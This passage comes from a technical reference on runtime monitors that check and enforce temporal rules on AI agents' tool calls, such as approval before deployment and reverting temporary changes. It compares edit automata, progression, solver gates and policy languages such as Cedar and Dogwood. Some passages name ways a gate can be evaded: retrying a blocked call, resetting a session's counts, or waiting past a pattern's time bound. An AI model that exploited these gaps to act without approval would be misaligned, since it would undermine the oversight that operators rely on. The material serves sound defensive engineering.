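Schneider's monitor can only permit or stop. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied a stronger kind, the edit automaton, which can also suppress an action that the program attempted or insert one that it did not. They use these powers to hold actions back while the run so far violates the rule, and to release them once it complies. For R3 this would work as follows:

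| Agent's call | Calls held back afterwards | Calls released to the tools |
|---|---|---|
| fix src/billing.py | none | the fix |
| turn on verbose logging in config/debug.yaml | logging change | none |
| fix src/billing.py again | logging change, second fix | none |
| restore config/debug.yaml | none | logging change, second fix, restoration |

If the session ends before the last call, the automaton never releases the two held calls, and only the first fix reaches the file system. R3 holds either way, and the automaton releases all the calls of a compliant session in their original order.

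Ligatti and colleagues prove that, on runs that end, this method works for every rule that an algorithm can check on a finished trace and that the empty trace satisfies. This includes all four of the agent's rules. On infinite runs, the method also requires that a run satisfy the rule exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. For example, a program that always opens one resource before closing the previous one eventually closes every resource, but after the start at least one is always open, so the automaton would never release anything. An agent that ran continuously with overlapping temporary changes would have the same problem.

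The bigger difficulty is that the agent needs the results of its actions. It turned on verbose logging to read the logs, and if the automaton holds that change back, the logs stay as they were. The automaton also has to tell the agent, falsely, that the change succeeded. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that this pretence fails when an action depends on an outside system, since a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. Basin and colleagues object more generally that it is unclear how an edit automaton and the system it monitors are supposed to interact.

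One practical answer, used in *Cordon* (2026) by Chen, Dong and colleagues, is to run local changes in a shadow copy of the workspace, so that later calls get realistic results, and to hold outgoing messages in an outbox. The system checks the whole task before it makes anything permanent. In 45 risky workflows, ordinary execution let a forbidden effect through every time. Checks modelled on existing defences caught 14 in advance, and Cordon caught all 45. The gap would probably be smaller on everyday work, because these were multi-tool workflows, where checking the whole task has the greatest advantage over checking single calls.

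### Adding the missing action

The other approach is to allow the temporary change and insert the revert later. An edit automaton acts only when the program attempts an action, so it can insert the revert at the end of a session only if it receives the session's end as an event. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, removes this restriction with enforcers that can issue commands at any time.

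*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a simple way to revert an agent's actions. Its software logs each action, pairs it with an operation that undoes it, and runs the undo operations in reverse order if the task fails beyond recovery. The order matters when an agent has changed the same file twice, because undoing the first change first would leave the file as it was between the two changes.

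An enforcer of R3 thus needs a power that the other rules don't require. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which formalises parts of European data protection law, labels events as observable, suppressable or causable. In those terms, the rules so far need the following:

| Rule | Must suppress | Must cause | Must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | the agent's writes under /prod | nothing | those writes |
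| R2 | deployments | nothing | edits, approvals, deployments |
| R3, by inserting reverts | nothing | reverts | temporary changes, reverts, end of session |
| R4 | deletions | nothing | deletions |
| Production never changes | everyone's writes to production | nothing | those writes |

Causing a revert is less reliable than refusing a write. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensating action is a separate operation that needs its own permissions, can itself fail, and may not reverse every consequence. For example, restoring config/debug.yaml does not remove customer data that verbose logging has already copied into a log. In a related example from Basin and colleagues, a system must undo its actions in reverse order after a failure before it does anything else. A monitor that cannot prevent failures cannot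 enforce this rule, because a second failure may occur halfway through the undoing.

Some actions cannot be undone, so there is no corrective operation to insert. Ray considers the rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. If the gate allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and if the gate blocks the payment, it may ruin a session that would have complied. An edit automaton could enforce the rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, but Ray's gate must decide on each call at once. The two results are consistent because they make different assumptions about whether the payment can be delayed.

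*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much waiting helps. The system runs reversible actions immediately and holds irreversible ones, such as emails, until the whole task is ready to become final. Meanwhile it tells the agent that the email is queued, which avoids the false report of success. In a test with 500 emails from tasks that were later abandoned, for instance after a timeout or a tool failure, Atomix sent none, whereas a system that relied on compensation alone sent 400. Both systems sent all 500 emails from valid tasks.

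Someone still has to classify each tool correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified the email tool, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. Waiting also cannot ensure that two irreversible actions succeed or fail together, since the first email may go out and the second then fail permanently. Waiting does not help if the agent needs a reply to an email to continue.

### What an edit reveals

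Even a monitor that can suppress and insert actions cannot enforce some rules. Suppose an agent can read an API key, but its edits must reveal nothing about the key. The agent reads the key and then writes "timeout: 30" into a configuration file. If it would have written 30 whatever the key was, the edit reveals nothing about the key. If it writes 30 for keys that begin with a letter and 60 for keys that begin with a digit, anyone who reads the file learns something about the key. The trace is the same in both cases, because they differ only in what the agent would have done with another key.

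This rule fails the first of Schneider's conditions because it is not a property. Each execution satisfies or violates a property by itself, so removing executions from a compliant set leaves the rest compliant. A set of sessions complies with this rule if both timeouts occur with every key, because the timeout then reveals nothing about the key. But if we keep only the sessions that pair 30 with a letter or 60 with a digit, the timeout reveals the kind of key, and the remaining sessions break the rule.

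Goguen and Meseguer defined a rule of this sort, noninterference, in 1982. According to Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider introduced the general term "hyperproperty" in 2008 for rules that relate several executions. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, which *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) interprets as the set of systems that a policy allows. The logic HyperLTL adds quantifiers over traces, so that one can write

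∀π ∀π′ (G same_public_inputs(π, π′) → G same_edits(π, π′))

or "any two sessions with the same public inputs have the same edits", whatever the key was in each.

That version is too strict for most agents. As *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (2022) explains, it requires the system to behave deterministically for anyone who sees only the public part. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two sessions can differ even with the same key. A weaker version requires that for any two sessions π and π′, a third session is possible with the public inputs and edits of π and the secret inputs of π′. This permits randomness but ignores probabilities. An agent that wrote 30 in 99% of sessions with one kind of key and in 1% with the other could pass, even though the timeout would be strong evidence of which kind of key it had.

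A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property. Schneider observes that all monitors that claim to stop information flow do this, and the rule against sending after a file read is an example. Here the stricter rule could be "no edits after reading the key". This rule is easy to enforce, but an agent that needs to read the key to test a payment service could not fix the service afterwards.

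Information-flow control is usually less drastic. It labels secret data, passes the label on to whatever the data influences, and blocks labelled data at the exits. With a language model, it is hard to tell what the data has influenced. Cai and Wen (2026) argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that a secret can spread through paraphrase, through its effect on the agent's decisions, and through memory that lasts into later sessions, none of which shows up as copied text. If the software instead labels everything the model produces after reading the key, it again blocks nearly every edit.

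*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that dividing the tools and the work among several agents reduces this loss but cannot eliminate it, and concludes that such systems need controlled ways to remove labels. A human reviewer could remove labels after reading each edit, but would be no better able than the monitor to tell whether the number in "timeout: 30" depends on the key.

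## How does a monitor check a rule at each step?

Suppose the agent has just made its last tweak to src/billing.py and now proposes deploy(billing). In the gate that Xiao and colleagues built, the call doesn't go straight to the deployment tool. A hook in the software around the model intercepts it, and the gate then does the following:

1. It grounds the call, which means working out which predicates are true of it. Here deploy is true, while edit and approve are false.
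2. It advances the monitor for each rule by one step, using those truth values.
3. It lets the tool run if no rule is permanently broken. Otherwise it rejects the call and removes it from the trace and from any counts.
4. When the tool returns, it fills in the result, evaluates the predicates that depend on the result, and checks the rules again before the agent receives anything.

R2 needs the check on the result because nobody has answered yet when the agent proposes ask_human("Deploy billing?"). The gate can set "approve" only after the tool returns. If a result breaks an assumption in the contract, the gate can withhold that result from the agent, but it can't undo what the tool did to produce it.

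To advance a monitor, the gate usually stores a few bits about earlier steps, runs an automaton compiled from the rule beforehand, or rewrites the rule after every step. These methods avoid rereading the whole trace at every call, which would get slower as the session went on.

### One bit for R2

For R2, G(deploy → (¬edit S approve)), a monitor needs to remember only whether ¬edit S approve was true one step earlier. It keeps this in a single bit, "ok", which starts at 0, and updates it at each step:

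ok := approve ∨ (ok ∧ ¬edit)

An approval sets the bit, an edit clears it, and any other call leaves it alone. The gate allows a deployment only if the bit is 1. Here is a five-step run in which the agent runs the tests between the approval and the tweak:

| Step | Proposed call | ok before | edit | approve | ok after | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | write(src/billing.py, the fix) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | allows |
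| 2 | ask_human, who answers "approved" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | allows |
| 3 | run(the test suite) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | allows |
| 4 | write(src/billing.py, one more tweak) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | allows |
| 5 | deploy(billing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuses |

The agent can now ask the human again. If the answer is yes, the bit becomes 1 and the same deployment goes through.

Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, showed how to generate code like this from any formula with past operators. Their generator numbers the formula and all its parts so that every formula has a lower number than its own parts. The monitor then works from the highest number down, which means that the parts are ready before the whole. For R2 the code for each step would be:

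```
now[5] ← approve
now[4] ← edit
now[3] ← not now[4]
now[2] ← now[5] or (now[3] and pre[2])
now[1] ← deploy
now[0] ← not now[1] or now[2]
```

"now" holds the values at this step and "pre" those at the previous one. If now[0] is 0, the agent has broken the rule. Otherwise, the program copies "now" into "pre" and waits for the next event. The only old value it uses is pre[2], so one bit is enough for R2. In general, however long the session gets, this method takes time proportional to the formula's length at each event and needs two bits of memory for each part of the formula. A version that uses less memory keeps one bit per past operator.

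In the stricter form of R2, each approval allows only one deployment. The gate must check the bit's old value before computing ok := approve ∨ (ok ∧ ¬edit ∧ ¬deploy), just as Y in the formula refers to the previous step.

The method works for R1, R2 and R4. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) shows that safety properties are exactly the rules of the form "always P", where P is a condition on the trace so far. R3 is not a safety property, so it needs another method.

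### Compiling the rule into an automaton

An automaton can check any LTLf rule, including R3. Before the session starts, software translates the formula into an automaton with a finite set of states. From each state, each combination of predicate values leads to exactly one next state. A session satisfies the rule if it ends in a state marked as accepting. In *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020), De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues first translate the formula into an automaton that may have several possible next states, then use a standard algorithm to make it deterministic. Each stage can increase the size exponentially, so in the worst case the final automaton is doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

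R3 needs only two states:

| Current state | Accepting? | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| nothing owed | yes | "revert owed" after a temporary change without a revert, otherwise the same |
| revert owed | no | "nothing owed" after a revert, otherwise the same |

A plain yes or no would be a poor verdict on a session in the state "revert owed". The agent has not satisfied R3, but it still can. Monitors therefore often give one of four verdicts:

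- **Permanently satisfied:** the trace so far satisfies the rule, and so would every continuation.
- **Currently satisfied:** the trace so far satisfies the rule, but some continuation would break it.
- **Currently violated:** the trace so far does not satisfy the rule, but some continuation would.
- **Permanently violated:** the trace so far does not satisfy the rule, and no continuation would.

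Software can label each state with one of these verdicts in advance by checking which states the automaton can reach from it. For example, an accepting state is labelled "permanently satisfied" if it leads only to accepting states. During the session, the monitor just moves to the next state and reads its label.

The session from the start of this reference, run without a gate, produces all four verdicts if we add a rule that the agent must run the tests at least once:

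| After step | R2 | R3 | Run the tests at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: read a file | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently violated |
| 2: turn on verbose logging | currently satisfied | currently violated | currently violated |
| 4: run the tests | currently satisfied | currently violated | permanently satisfied |
| 8: deploy an unapproved tweak | permanently violated | currently violated | permanently satisfied |

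R2 goes straight from "currently satisfied" to "permanently violated", as safety properties always do. R3 never gets a permanent verdict, because the agent can always make another temporary change or revert the last one. When the session ends, no continuations are left, so "currently violated" becomes "violated".

If the automaton for R4 did its own counting, it would need more states for a higher limit. If the counter is outside the automaton, as in the gate of Xiao and colleagues, two states are enough for any limit.

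The drawback is that such an automaton contains no information about how counts behave. Take the rule F(deploy ∧ deletions ≤ 5), which requires the agent to deploy at some point after at most five deletions. If the agent deletes six files before it deploys anything, the rule can no longer be satisfied, since the count never falls. But the automaton treats "deletions ≤ 5" like any other predicate, which could become true again, so it reports "currently violated". Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, give an example with a number that must rise at every step and must at some point equal 2. After the number jumps from 0 to 3, the plain automaton again reports "currently violated", although the rule can no longer be satisfied. Their monitors take the arithmetic into account and report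 the permanent violation at once, but no algorithm can reach a verdict in every case for arithmetic rules in general.

### Rewriting the rule after each step

Progression does without a ready-made automaton. The monitor keeps a formula that states what the rest of the session must satisfy, and rewrites it after each step. Predicates become true or false, and the temporal operators unfold. If φ′ is φ rewritten for the current step, and the session continues, then:

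- X φ becomes φ
- F φ becomes φ′ ∨ F φ
- G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ))

R3 starts as G(temp → F revert), and steps without a temporary change leave it as it is. When the agent turns on verbose logging, temp is true and revert is false, so the formula becomes

F revert ∧ G(temp → F revert)

The added F revert means that the agent still has to revert its change. It stays in the formula until the agent does so, and then the formula is the original rule again. These two formulas correspond to the two states of the automaton above. Progression creates such states only as the session reaches them, which saves a lot of computation when the full automaton would be huge.

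*Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification* (Roşu and Havelund, 2005) describes an early use of the method at NASA, to test the software that controlled the K9 rover. One kind of rule required that whenever an action starts, it eventually succeeds, which has the same form as R3.

Winkler and colleagues get all four verdicts from progression by rewriting the formula twice at each step, once as if the session ended there and once as if it continued. The first result shows whether the trace so far satisfies the rule. A solver then uses the second to check whether any continuation could change that. This method detects every violation at the earliest possible step, but each solver check can take a lot of computation.

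Xiao and colleagues also use progression, but without the solver. Their gate reports a permanent violation only when the formula simplifies to "false". It never raises a false alarm this way, but it can be late. Suppose a team adds a freeze to R3, so that the agent may not revert anything after a deployment:

G(temp → F revert) ∧ G(deploy → G ¬revert)

The agent turns on verbose logging and then deploys. The formula now contains F revert ∧ G ¬revert, which no continuation can satisfy. But if the next call is a read, this part unfolds to (false ∨ F revert) ∧ (true ∧ G ¬revert), which simplifies back to F revert ∧ G ¬revert. It would become "false" only if the agent tried to revert the file, and the gate would then block the revert. The gate therefore allows the deployment, which it should have refused, and the session fails at the end.

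According to *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026), progression over infinite traces generally yields exact verdicts only if the simplifier turns every unsatisfiable formula into "false" and every formula that cannot fail into "true". Ordinary simplification is enough for R1, R2 and R4 on their own, because each becomes "false" at the call that violates it.

A solver would not have helped if the team had written the freeze as a separate contract. Xiao and colleagues check each contract separately, and each of the two can still be satisfied on its own after the deployment. Their advance check for conflicting contracts would find no conflict either, because an agent can satisfy both by reverting its changes before deploying.

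### The cost of a check

Winkler and colleagues compared automata with progression on 3,637 pairs of rules and traces from business processes, where each rule combined many smaller constraints. With a limit of 180 seconds per pair, automata handled 2,621 pairs and progression handled 3,535. When automata succeeded, they were usually faster, with a median of 0.01 seconds for a whole trace using the better of two software libraries, compared with 0.19 seconds for progression. Building the automata took over 90% of their total time. A combination that starts with progression and switches to the automaton once it is ready handled 3,577 pairs.

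Building the automaton is thus worthwhile for a rule of moderate size that applies to many sessions. Progression is safer for very large rules, although its worst case is also bad, because the formula doubles in length at each step. Progression's advantage was larger on 36 problems with arithmetic, where it handled 32 and automata handled 19.

None of this matters much for rules as short as R1 to R4. On a laptop with 43 contracts loaded, Xiao and colleagues' gate took a median of 0.59 milliseconds per call, including grounding, and less than 1.4 milliseconds for 99% of calls. They put the overhead at about 50 milliseconds for a trained classifier and about 500 milliseconds for a filter built on a language model. Their check takes no longer late in a session than at the start.

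### What happens after a refusal

In Xiao and colleagues' system, each contract specifies how the gate handles a violation. By default it blocks the call, but it can instead redirect the call to a safer alternative or escalate it to a human. For R2, redirecting might mean deploying to a test server. If the gate escalates, the human's "yes" has to count as an approval, or the gate would block the same deployment again.

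The agent receives a message with the name of the contract, a brief reason for the refusal and, where possible, a suggested next step. For example, if the agent tried to deploy without approval, the suggestion could be to ask a human first. Without this message, the agent may try small variations of the refused call.

The gate also prompts the agent to take actions that a rule requires. If a smoke test must immediately follow every deployment, the gate prompts the agent to run it as soon as the deployment completes and rejects any other call. For R3, the gate waits until the end of the session, then lists the changes that still need reverting and prompts the agent to revert them. If the agent doesn't, the gate records a failure.

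Elkoussy and Perez tested two other responses. "Block-and-warn" refuses a call once but allows it if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. This is reasonable for a rule that may have exceptions, but under R2 it would let an agent deploy unapproved code by trying twice, although agents rarely repeated refused calls in their tests. "Soft-block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule. This prevents endless retries but also stops the agent from recovering, so an agent that had just turned on verbose logging would leave it on.

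### Asking a solver while the model writes

The gates described so far wait for the model to finish a call and then send any refusal back as a message. Agent-C, the system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, makes the check part of generating the call. It translates each rule into first-order logic, with variables that stand for positions in the trace. The rule that an approval must come before any deployment becomes

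∀t (deploy(t) → ∃t′ < t approve(t′))

This is weaker than R2, because a later edit does not cancel the approval. Agent-C rules can also query the tools' state, so a team could get closer to R2 with a function that compares the approved code with the current code.

When the model has written a complete call, Agent-C gives the solver Z3 the trace so far, the proposed call and the rules. Z3 checks whether any complete trace could begin this way and satisfy the rules. If Z3 finds that one could, Agent-C sends the call to the tool. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call, even if Z3 has only reached its two-minute limit, so a timeout can block a legitimate call but cannot let a forbidden one through.

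Because Z3 checks possible continuations against all the rules together, Agent-C would refuse the deployment in the freeze example, where progression alone would not. R3 can still be violated. When the model stops making calls, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and runs Z3 again. If a revert is still missing, the session ends with an error and the debug setting stays on. The proof of compliance by Kamath and colleagues covers only sessions that end without such an error.

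Agent-C's method for making the model try again depends on its access to the model. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can read the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and control which one comes next. It has the model write the tool's name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where the tool requires a number, Agent-C deletes only that argument and has the model rewrite it. If Z3 rejects the finished call, Agent-C returns to the point before the tool's name and makes the model less likely to repeat the rejected choice.

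Companies that offer closed models don't release all these probabilities, so Agent-C must let the model finish, check the call, and resend the entire prompt if the call breaks a rule. This version works much more like an ordinary gate. In both versions, after a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C issues a harmless call that records an error message, which the model receives at its next step. That message probably matters more for closed models, because Kamath and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature zero, where the same prompt tends to produce the same call.

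With the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on retail customer-service tasks, Agent-C discarded an average of 18 generated tokens per model call when it didn't have to resend the prompt, and 257 when it did. On airline tasks, the averages were 23 and 498. Compliance was 100% either way, because every tool call must pass the check before it runs.

Even with backtracking, the procedure takes noticeable time. With the larger Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C and 333 seconds without rules. The solver accounts for only part of the extra time, because an agent following the rules also makes calls that an unrestricted agent skips, such as checking a customer's identity.

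## Which rule languages exist for AI agents, and what can each express?

Agent-C is one of several languages for agent rules that researchers and companies published in 2025 and 2026. Almost all of them can express R1, because it can be checked by looking at a single call. R2 is harder to express because it needs a rule that can refer to the order of earlier events. R3 is also hard, because many of these languages can forbid an action but not require one.

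### Rules about a single call

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a language, AgentSpec, whose rules name an event that triggers them, conditions to check and responses to enforce. R1 looks like this:

```
rule @no_prod_writes
trigger write
check path_under_prod
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger can be an action that the agent is about to take, a change in the state it observes, or the end of its task. When the event occurs, the software checks the conditions and applies the response if all of them are true. The general responses are to end the whole run (stop), ask the user whether to proceed (user_inspection), run a predefined action (invoke_action), or tell the model that it is about to break a rule and have it plan something else (llm_self_examine). Ending the run is a drastic response to one bad path, and when Kamath and colleagues compared AgentSpec with Agent-C,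 they had AgentSpec reject the call instead.

AgentSpec has no temporal operators, but its conditions are Python functions that receive the user's instruction and the trajectory so far. A team can therefore write R2:

```
rule @approved_deploys
trigger deploy
check !approved_since_last_edit
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Everything temporal about this rule is inside the function approved_since_last_edit, which somebody has to program. In one sense this makes AgentSpec more expressive than any logic, because the function can compute whatever Python can. However, a reader can't tell from the rule exactly what it means, for example whether deleting a source file cancels an approval. Tools that analyse temporal formulas can't be used on the rule either, because it doesn't contain one.

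Cedar is a policy language from AWS, Amazon's cloud company, which uses it in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AgentCore's gateway sits between an agent and its remote tools and checks each request against the policies. A Cedar policy starts with "permit" or "forbid", then names a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource, and may add conditions. In shortened notation, R1 becomes:

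```
permit (principal, action == Action::"write", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"write", resource)
when { context.input.path like "/prod/*" };
```

The first policy is necessary because Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits. The second overrides it for paths under /prod, since a "forbid" takes precedence over a "permit" whatever order the policies are in. AgentSpec and Cedar have different defaults, so if someone adds a new tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can use it freely in AgentSpec but not at all in Cedar.

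Cedar cannot express R2. Compare two sessions:

- edit, approve, deploy
- approve, edit, deploy

R2 allows the deployment in the first and forbids it in the second. But the request deploy(billing) can be identical in both, and AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that Cedar always gives identical requests the same answer. Cedar can therefore enforce R2 only if the request includes the history, for example as a field called "approved". The field must not be an argument of the deploy call, because the model writes the arguments and could set it to true. AWS points out that the model cannot alter data in the caller's login token, so a separate service could record the approval there. That service would have to track edits and approvals, which is most of the work of monitoring R2.

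Cedar deliberately omits loops and stored state, which keeps each decision fast and lets software analyse a whole set of policies in advance.

### Amazon's policies since August 2026

AWS made AgentCore's policy feature generally available in March 2026. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes a gateway that evaluates each request before allowing or denying access to a tool. The policies could not refer to earlier requests. However, teams often want rules for agents about sequences of actions, such as getting approval before acting or not contacting outsiders after reading confidential data (InfoQ, 2026).

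In August 2026 Amazon removed this limit. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* announced "temporal policies", written in a new open-source language called Dogwood. AWS's documentation page *Temporal policies* confirms that their decisions depend on an agent's earlier actions within a session. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, but Dogwood adds a temporal clause. In this clause, "formerly within" requires a matching event in a given period, "since within" is the S operator with a time limit, and "count" and "sum" add up earlier events.

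According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the history can contain three kinds of event for each tool: a request, when the policies allow the call; a response, when the tool returns successfully; and an error, when a policy denies the call or the tool fails. With shortened names again, R2 is:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"deploy", resource)
when temporal {
  !Action::"write"::request{ eventResource: resource }
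  since within 24h
  Action::"ask_human"::response{
    eventResource: resource, output.approved: true }
};
```

This is almost a transcription of ¬edit S approve, but it also has to specify whether each event is a request or a response. The approval has to be a response, because the human's answer is in the output. For the write, a request is safer. AgentCore records a response shortly after the call completes, so if an agent sent a write and a deployment in quick succession, the gateway might check the deployment before the write's response was in the history. A write that failed halfway would leave no response at all, even if it had changed the file. A delay in recording the approval does no harm, because the gateway just refuses a deployment that comes too early.

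AWS also shows how to limit an approval to one use, with money transfers as the example. The policy requires that no transfer has completed since the approval. It tests for responses because the gateway includes the current request in the history, so a test for requests would block every transfer. Testing for responses keeps the current request from counting, as Y did in the formula for one deployment per approval. It is less strict than Y, since two deployments sent at the same moment could both pass before either had a response.

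A condition can cover a period of at most 24 hours. This makes R2 slightly stricter than the formula, because an approval expires after a day. It makes R4 looser. A Dogwood policy can count the deletions in a session and forbid the sixth, but the count excludes deletions that are more than a day old. The caller also supplies the session's ID and can reset the count by starting a new session, so AWS warns that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller. Starting a new session doesn't help an agent get round R2, because the new session begins without an approval.

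A policy can contain at most three temporal operators, and a policy engine can hold at most 25 temporal policies. Adding or changing a temporal policy ends the engine's open temporal sessions, because their recorded history no longer fits the rules. If a team tightened R2 while its agents were working, the agents would have to start new sessions and obtain new approvals.

### An earlier call and the present state

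Agent-C's rules consist of a few predicates over calls. R1 uses the simplest of them:

```
Forall(write(path = p), !contains(p, "/prod/"))
```

Exists requires at least one call of a given kind. Before, After and Seq each relate two calls. Before(P, c, Q, d) means that whenever the agent calls P and condition c is true, it must already have called Q with condition d true. After is the same except that the call to Q must come later. Seq requires both calls to occur, in that order, whereas Before is satisfied if the agent never calls P.

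None of these predicates can state that something did not happen between two calls, so Before alone gives only the weaker rule that some approval precedes each deployment. But d can compare the output of the earlier call with the tools' state at the time of the later one. Suppose the ask_human tool answers a "yes" with a fingerprint of the code that the human approved, meaning a short string computed from the code's contents. A rule very close to R2 is then:

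```
Before(
  deploy(service = s), True,
  f: ask_human(question = q),
  output(f) == state(code_fingerprint())
)
```

The agent may deploy only if the current code is identical to a version that a human approved. Kamath and colleagues use the same kind of rule in customer service, where the agent may open an order only if it belongs to the customer the agent has looked up.

The fingerprint rule and R2 give different results in two situations. If the agent makes an edit after the approval and then undoes it, R2 requires a new approval and the fingerprint rule doesn't. If a colleague changes the code after the approval, R2 allows the deployment, because the agent's trace contains no edit, while the fingerprint rule refuses it. The fingerprint rule is probably better for most teams, since they care about the code that goes live. However, it depends on the state not changing between the check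 and the deployment. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process modifies the tools' state, so their guarantee wouldn't cover another person's merge in that interval.

Kamath and colleagues propose to express a longer sequence, such as "P, then Q, then R", as a conjunction of Seq predicates, one for each pair of tools. This fails when calls repeat, because the predicates can match different occurrences of the same call. Suppose the rule is "test, then approve, then deploy", and the agent obtains approval, runs the tests, deploys and obtains approval again. All three predicates are true, because the tests come before the second approval, the first approval comes before the deployment, and the tests come before the deployment. Yet no approval came between the tests and the deployment. The conjunction works only if the arguments identify which call is meant.

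### Rules as database queries

At least two systems for agents use policies written in Datalog, a language for querying databases in which "if" rules derive new facts from recorded ones. According to Elkoussy and Perez, PCAS models the state of several agents with Datalog queries. Xiao and colleagues report that FORGE applies Datalog policies to systems of several agents and that each check returns "permit" or "deny".

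Datalog has no temporal operators, but if the facts include step numbers, it can express order by comparing them. In a general form of Datalog with negation, R2 is:

```
edited_between(A, D) :- approve(A), edit(E), deploy(D), A < E, E < D.
approved(D) :- approve(A), deploy(D), A < D, not edited_between(A, D).
deny(D) :- deploy(D), not approved(D).
```

The sign ":-" means "if". The first line finds each approval and deployment with an edit between them, the second finds the deployments that have an approval with no edit in between, and the third denies all other deployments. These rules are longer than the formula G(deploy → (¬edit S approve)), but a programmer who doesn't know temporal logic may find them easier to check.

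Unlike an LTLf formula, a Datalog rule can also refer to itself. Suppose the agent starts a script, which starts a second script, which writes under /prod. Given facts about which process started which, two short rules can follow such a chain to any length and attribute the write to the agent. An LTLf formula could use this result only if it were already supplied as a predicate.

### Formulas over the whole trace

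AgentLTL and ContrAgent, the system of Xiao and colleagues, are the closest of these languages to the logic in which this reference wrote the four rules. Both have only future operators, so R2 needs a future-only form, like the one given earlier for single-use approvals:

(¬deploy W approve) ∧ G(edit → (¬deploy W approve))

This formula permits the same traces as the version with S, as long as no call counts as more than one of edit, approval and deployment. ContrAgent has no W operator, but φ W ψ can be written as (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

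A ContrAgent rule takes its predicates from a fixed vocabulary, and software fills in the details. For R2 they would be:

- **deploy:** Call(deploy)
- **edit:** Call(write)
- **approve:** OutHas(ask_human, "^approved$")

OutHas tests whether a tool's result matches a pattern. The symbols ^ and $ mark the start and end of the text, and without them the answer "not approved" would count as an approval. R1 is G ¬ArgHas(write, path, "^/prod/"), and R4 is G(Cnt(delete) ≤ 5). The vocabulary also covers the caller's permissions, data that one agent reads from another, and the model's own words. A contract could therefore forbid the agent from telling the user that a service is live before deploying it, which a rule about tool calls alone could not do.

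The contracts refer only to tools and their data, so a team can reuse them with a different model. However, ContrAgent's small vocabulary leaves variables out of its formulas. To require a separate revert for each temporary file, a team would have to know the files in advance and write one contract for each.

AgentLTL does have variables, and any Python function can serve as a predicate. However, its built-in predicates test the whole trace, regardless of the step at which the formula is being evaluated. For example, Called(ask_human) is true at every step of a finished trace if the agent calls that tool anywhere in it. A version of R2 written with these predicates would therefore accept a session in which the agent deployed first and asked afterwards. The correct version uses Python functions that receive the trace and the current position. R1 also needs a Python function, because the built-in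 test for arguments compares whole values and can't match every path that begins with /prod.

The built-in ordering test, Before(ask_human, deploy), is no substitute because it compares only the first call of each tool, so later edits don't affect the result. It is also false when either call is missing, so an agent that never deploys would break the rule.

AgentLTL also gives each rule a weight. The compliance score of a session is

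1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

Suppose a team gives R1 a weight of 5, R2 a weight of 3, and R3 and R4 a weight of 1 each. The session at the start of this reference breaks R2 and R3, so it scores 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. A session that breaks only R1 scores 0.5, whether the agent wrote to production once or fifty times. Such scores are useful for comparing agents, and Elkoussy and Perez also use them as training rewards. They would be a poor basis for blocking, because an agent could make up for a write to production by following the other rules. The gate therefore ignores the weights and uses each rule's severity level, which ranges from logging a warning to halting the run.

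### Patterns of fixed length

*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) takes its notation from hardware verification, where engineers check sequences of signals against a clock. Its Python package, Oroboro, has no clock. Instead the user chooses a "sampling event" that moves time forward by one step, and in the paper's demonstration this is the moment just before each tool call. The main operators combine smaller patterns:

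- **a + b:** a matches, and b matches from the next event.
- **a >> b:** if a matches, b must match from the next event.
- **a | b:** at least one of the two matches.
- **a * (n, m):** a matches between n and m times in a row.

This notation suits procedures whose steps must directly follow one another. The rule that a smoke test must directly follow every deployment is written `deploy >> smoke_test`. In the paper's example, a transfer to a "greeting" agent must be followed by a greeting and then an immediate return to the main agent. When a pattern fails, the package prints which part failed and at which event, so the mistake is easy to find.

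R2 fits less well because any number of steps may separate an edit from the next deployment, while a repetition needs an upper limit. Let "quiet" be true when the agent is not deploying. With a limit of 50, the rule could be:

```
edit >> (approve | quiet * (1, 50) + approve | quiet * 51)
```

The rule requires that, after an edit, either an approval comes within 51 events or the agent doesn't deploy during them. If the agent waits longer and then deploys without approval, the pattern has already matched and the monitor reports nothing. The rule also misses a session in which the agent deploys without having edited or asked for approval. As in AgentSpec, a team can avoid both problems by writing a Python predicate that checks the history, but then the pattern language adds very little.

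### Rules that demand an action

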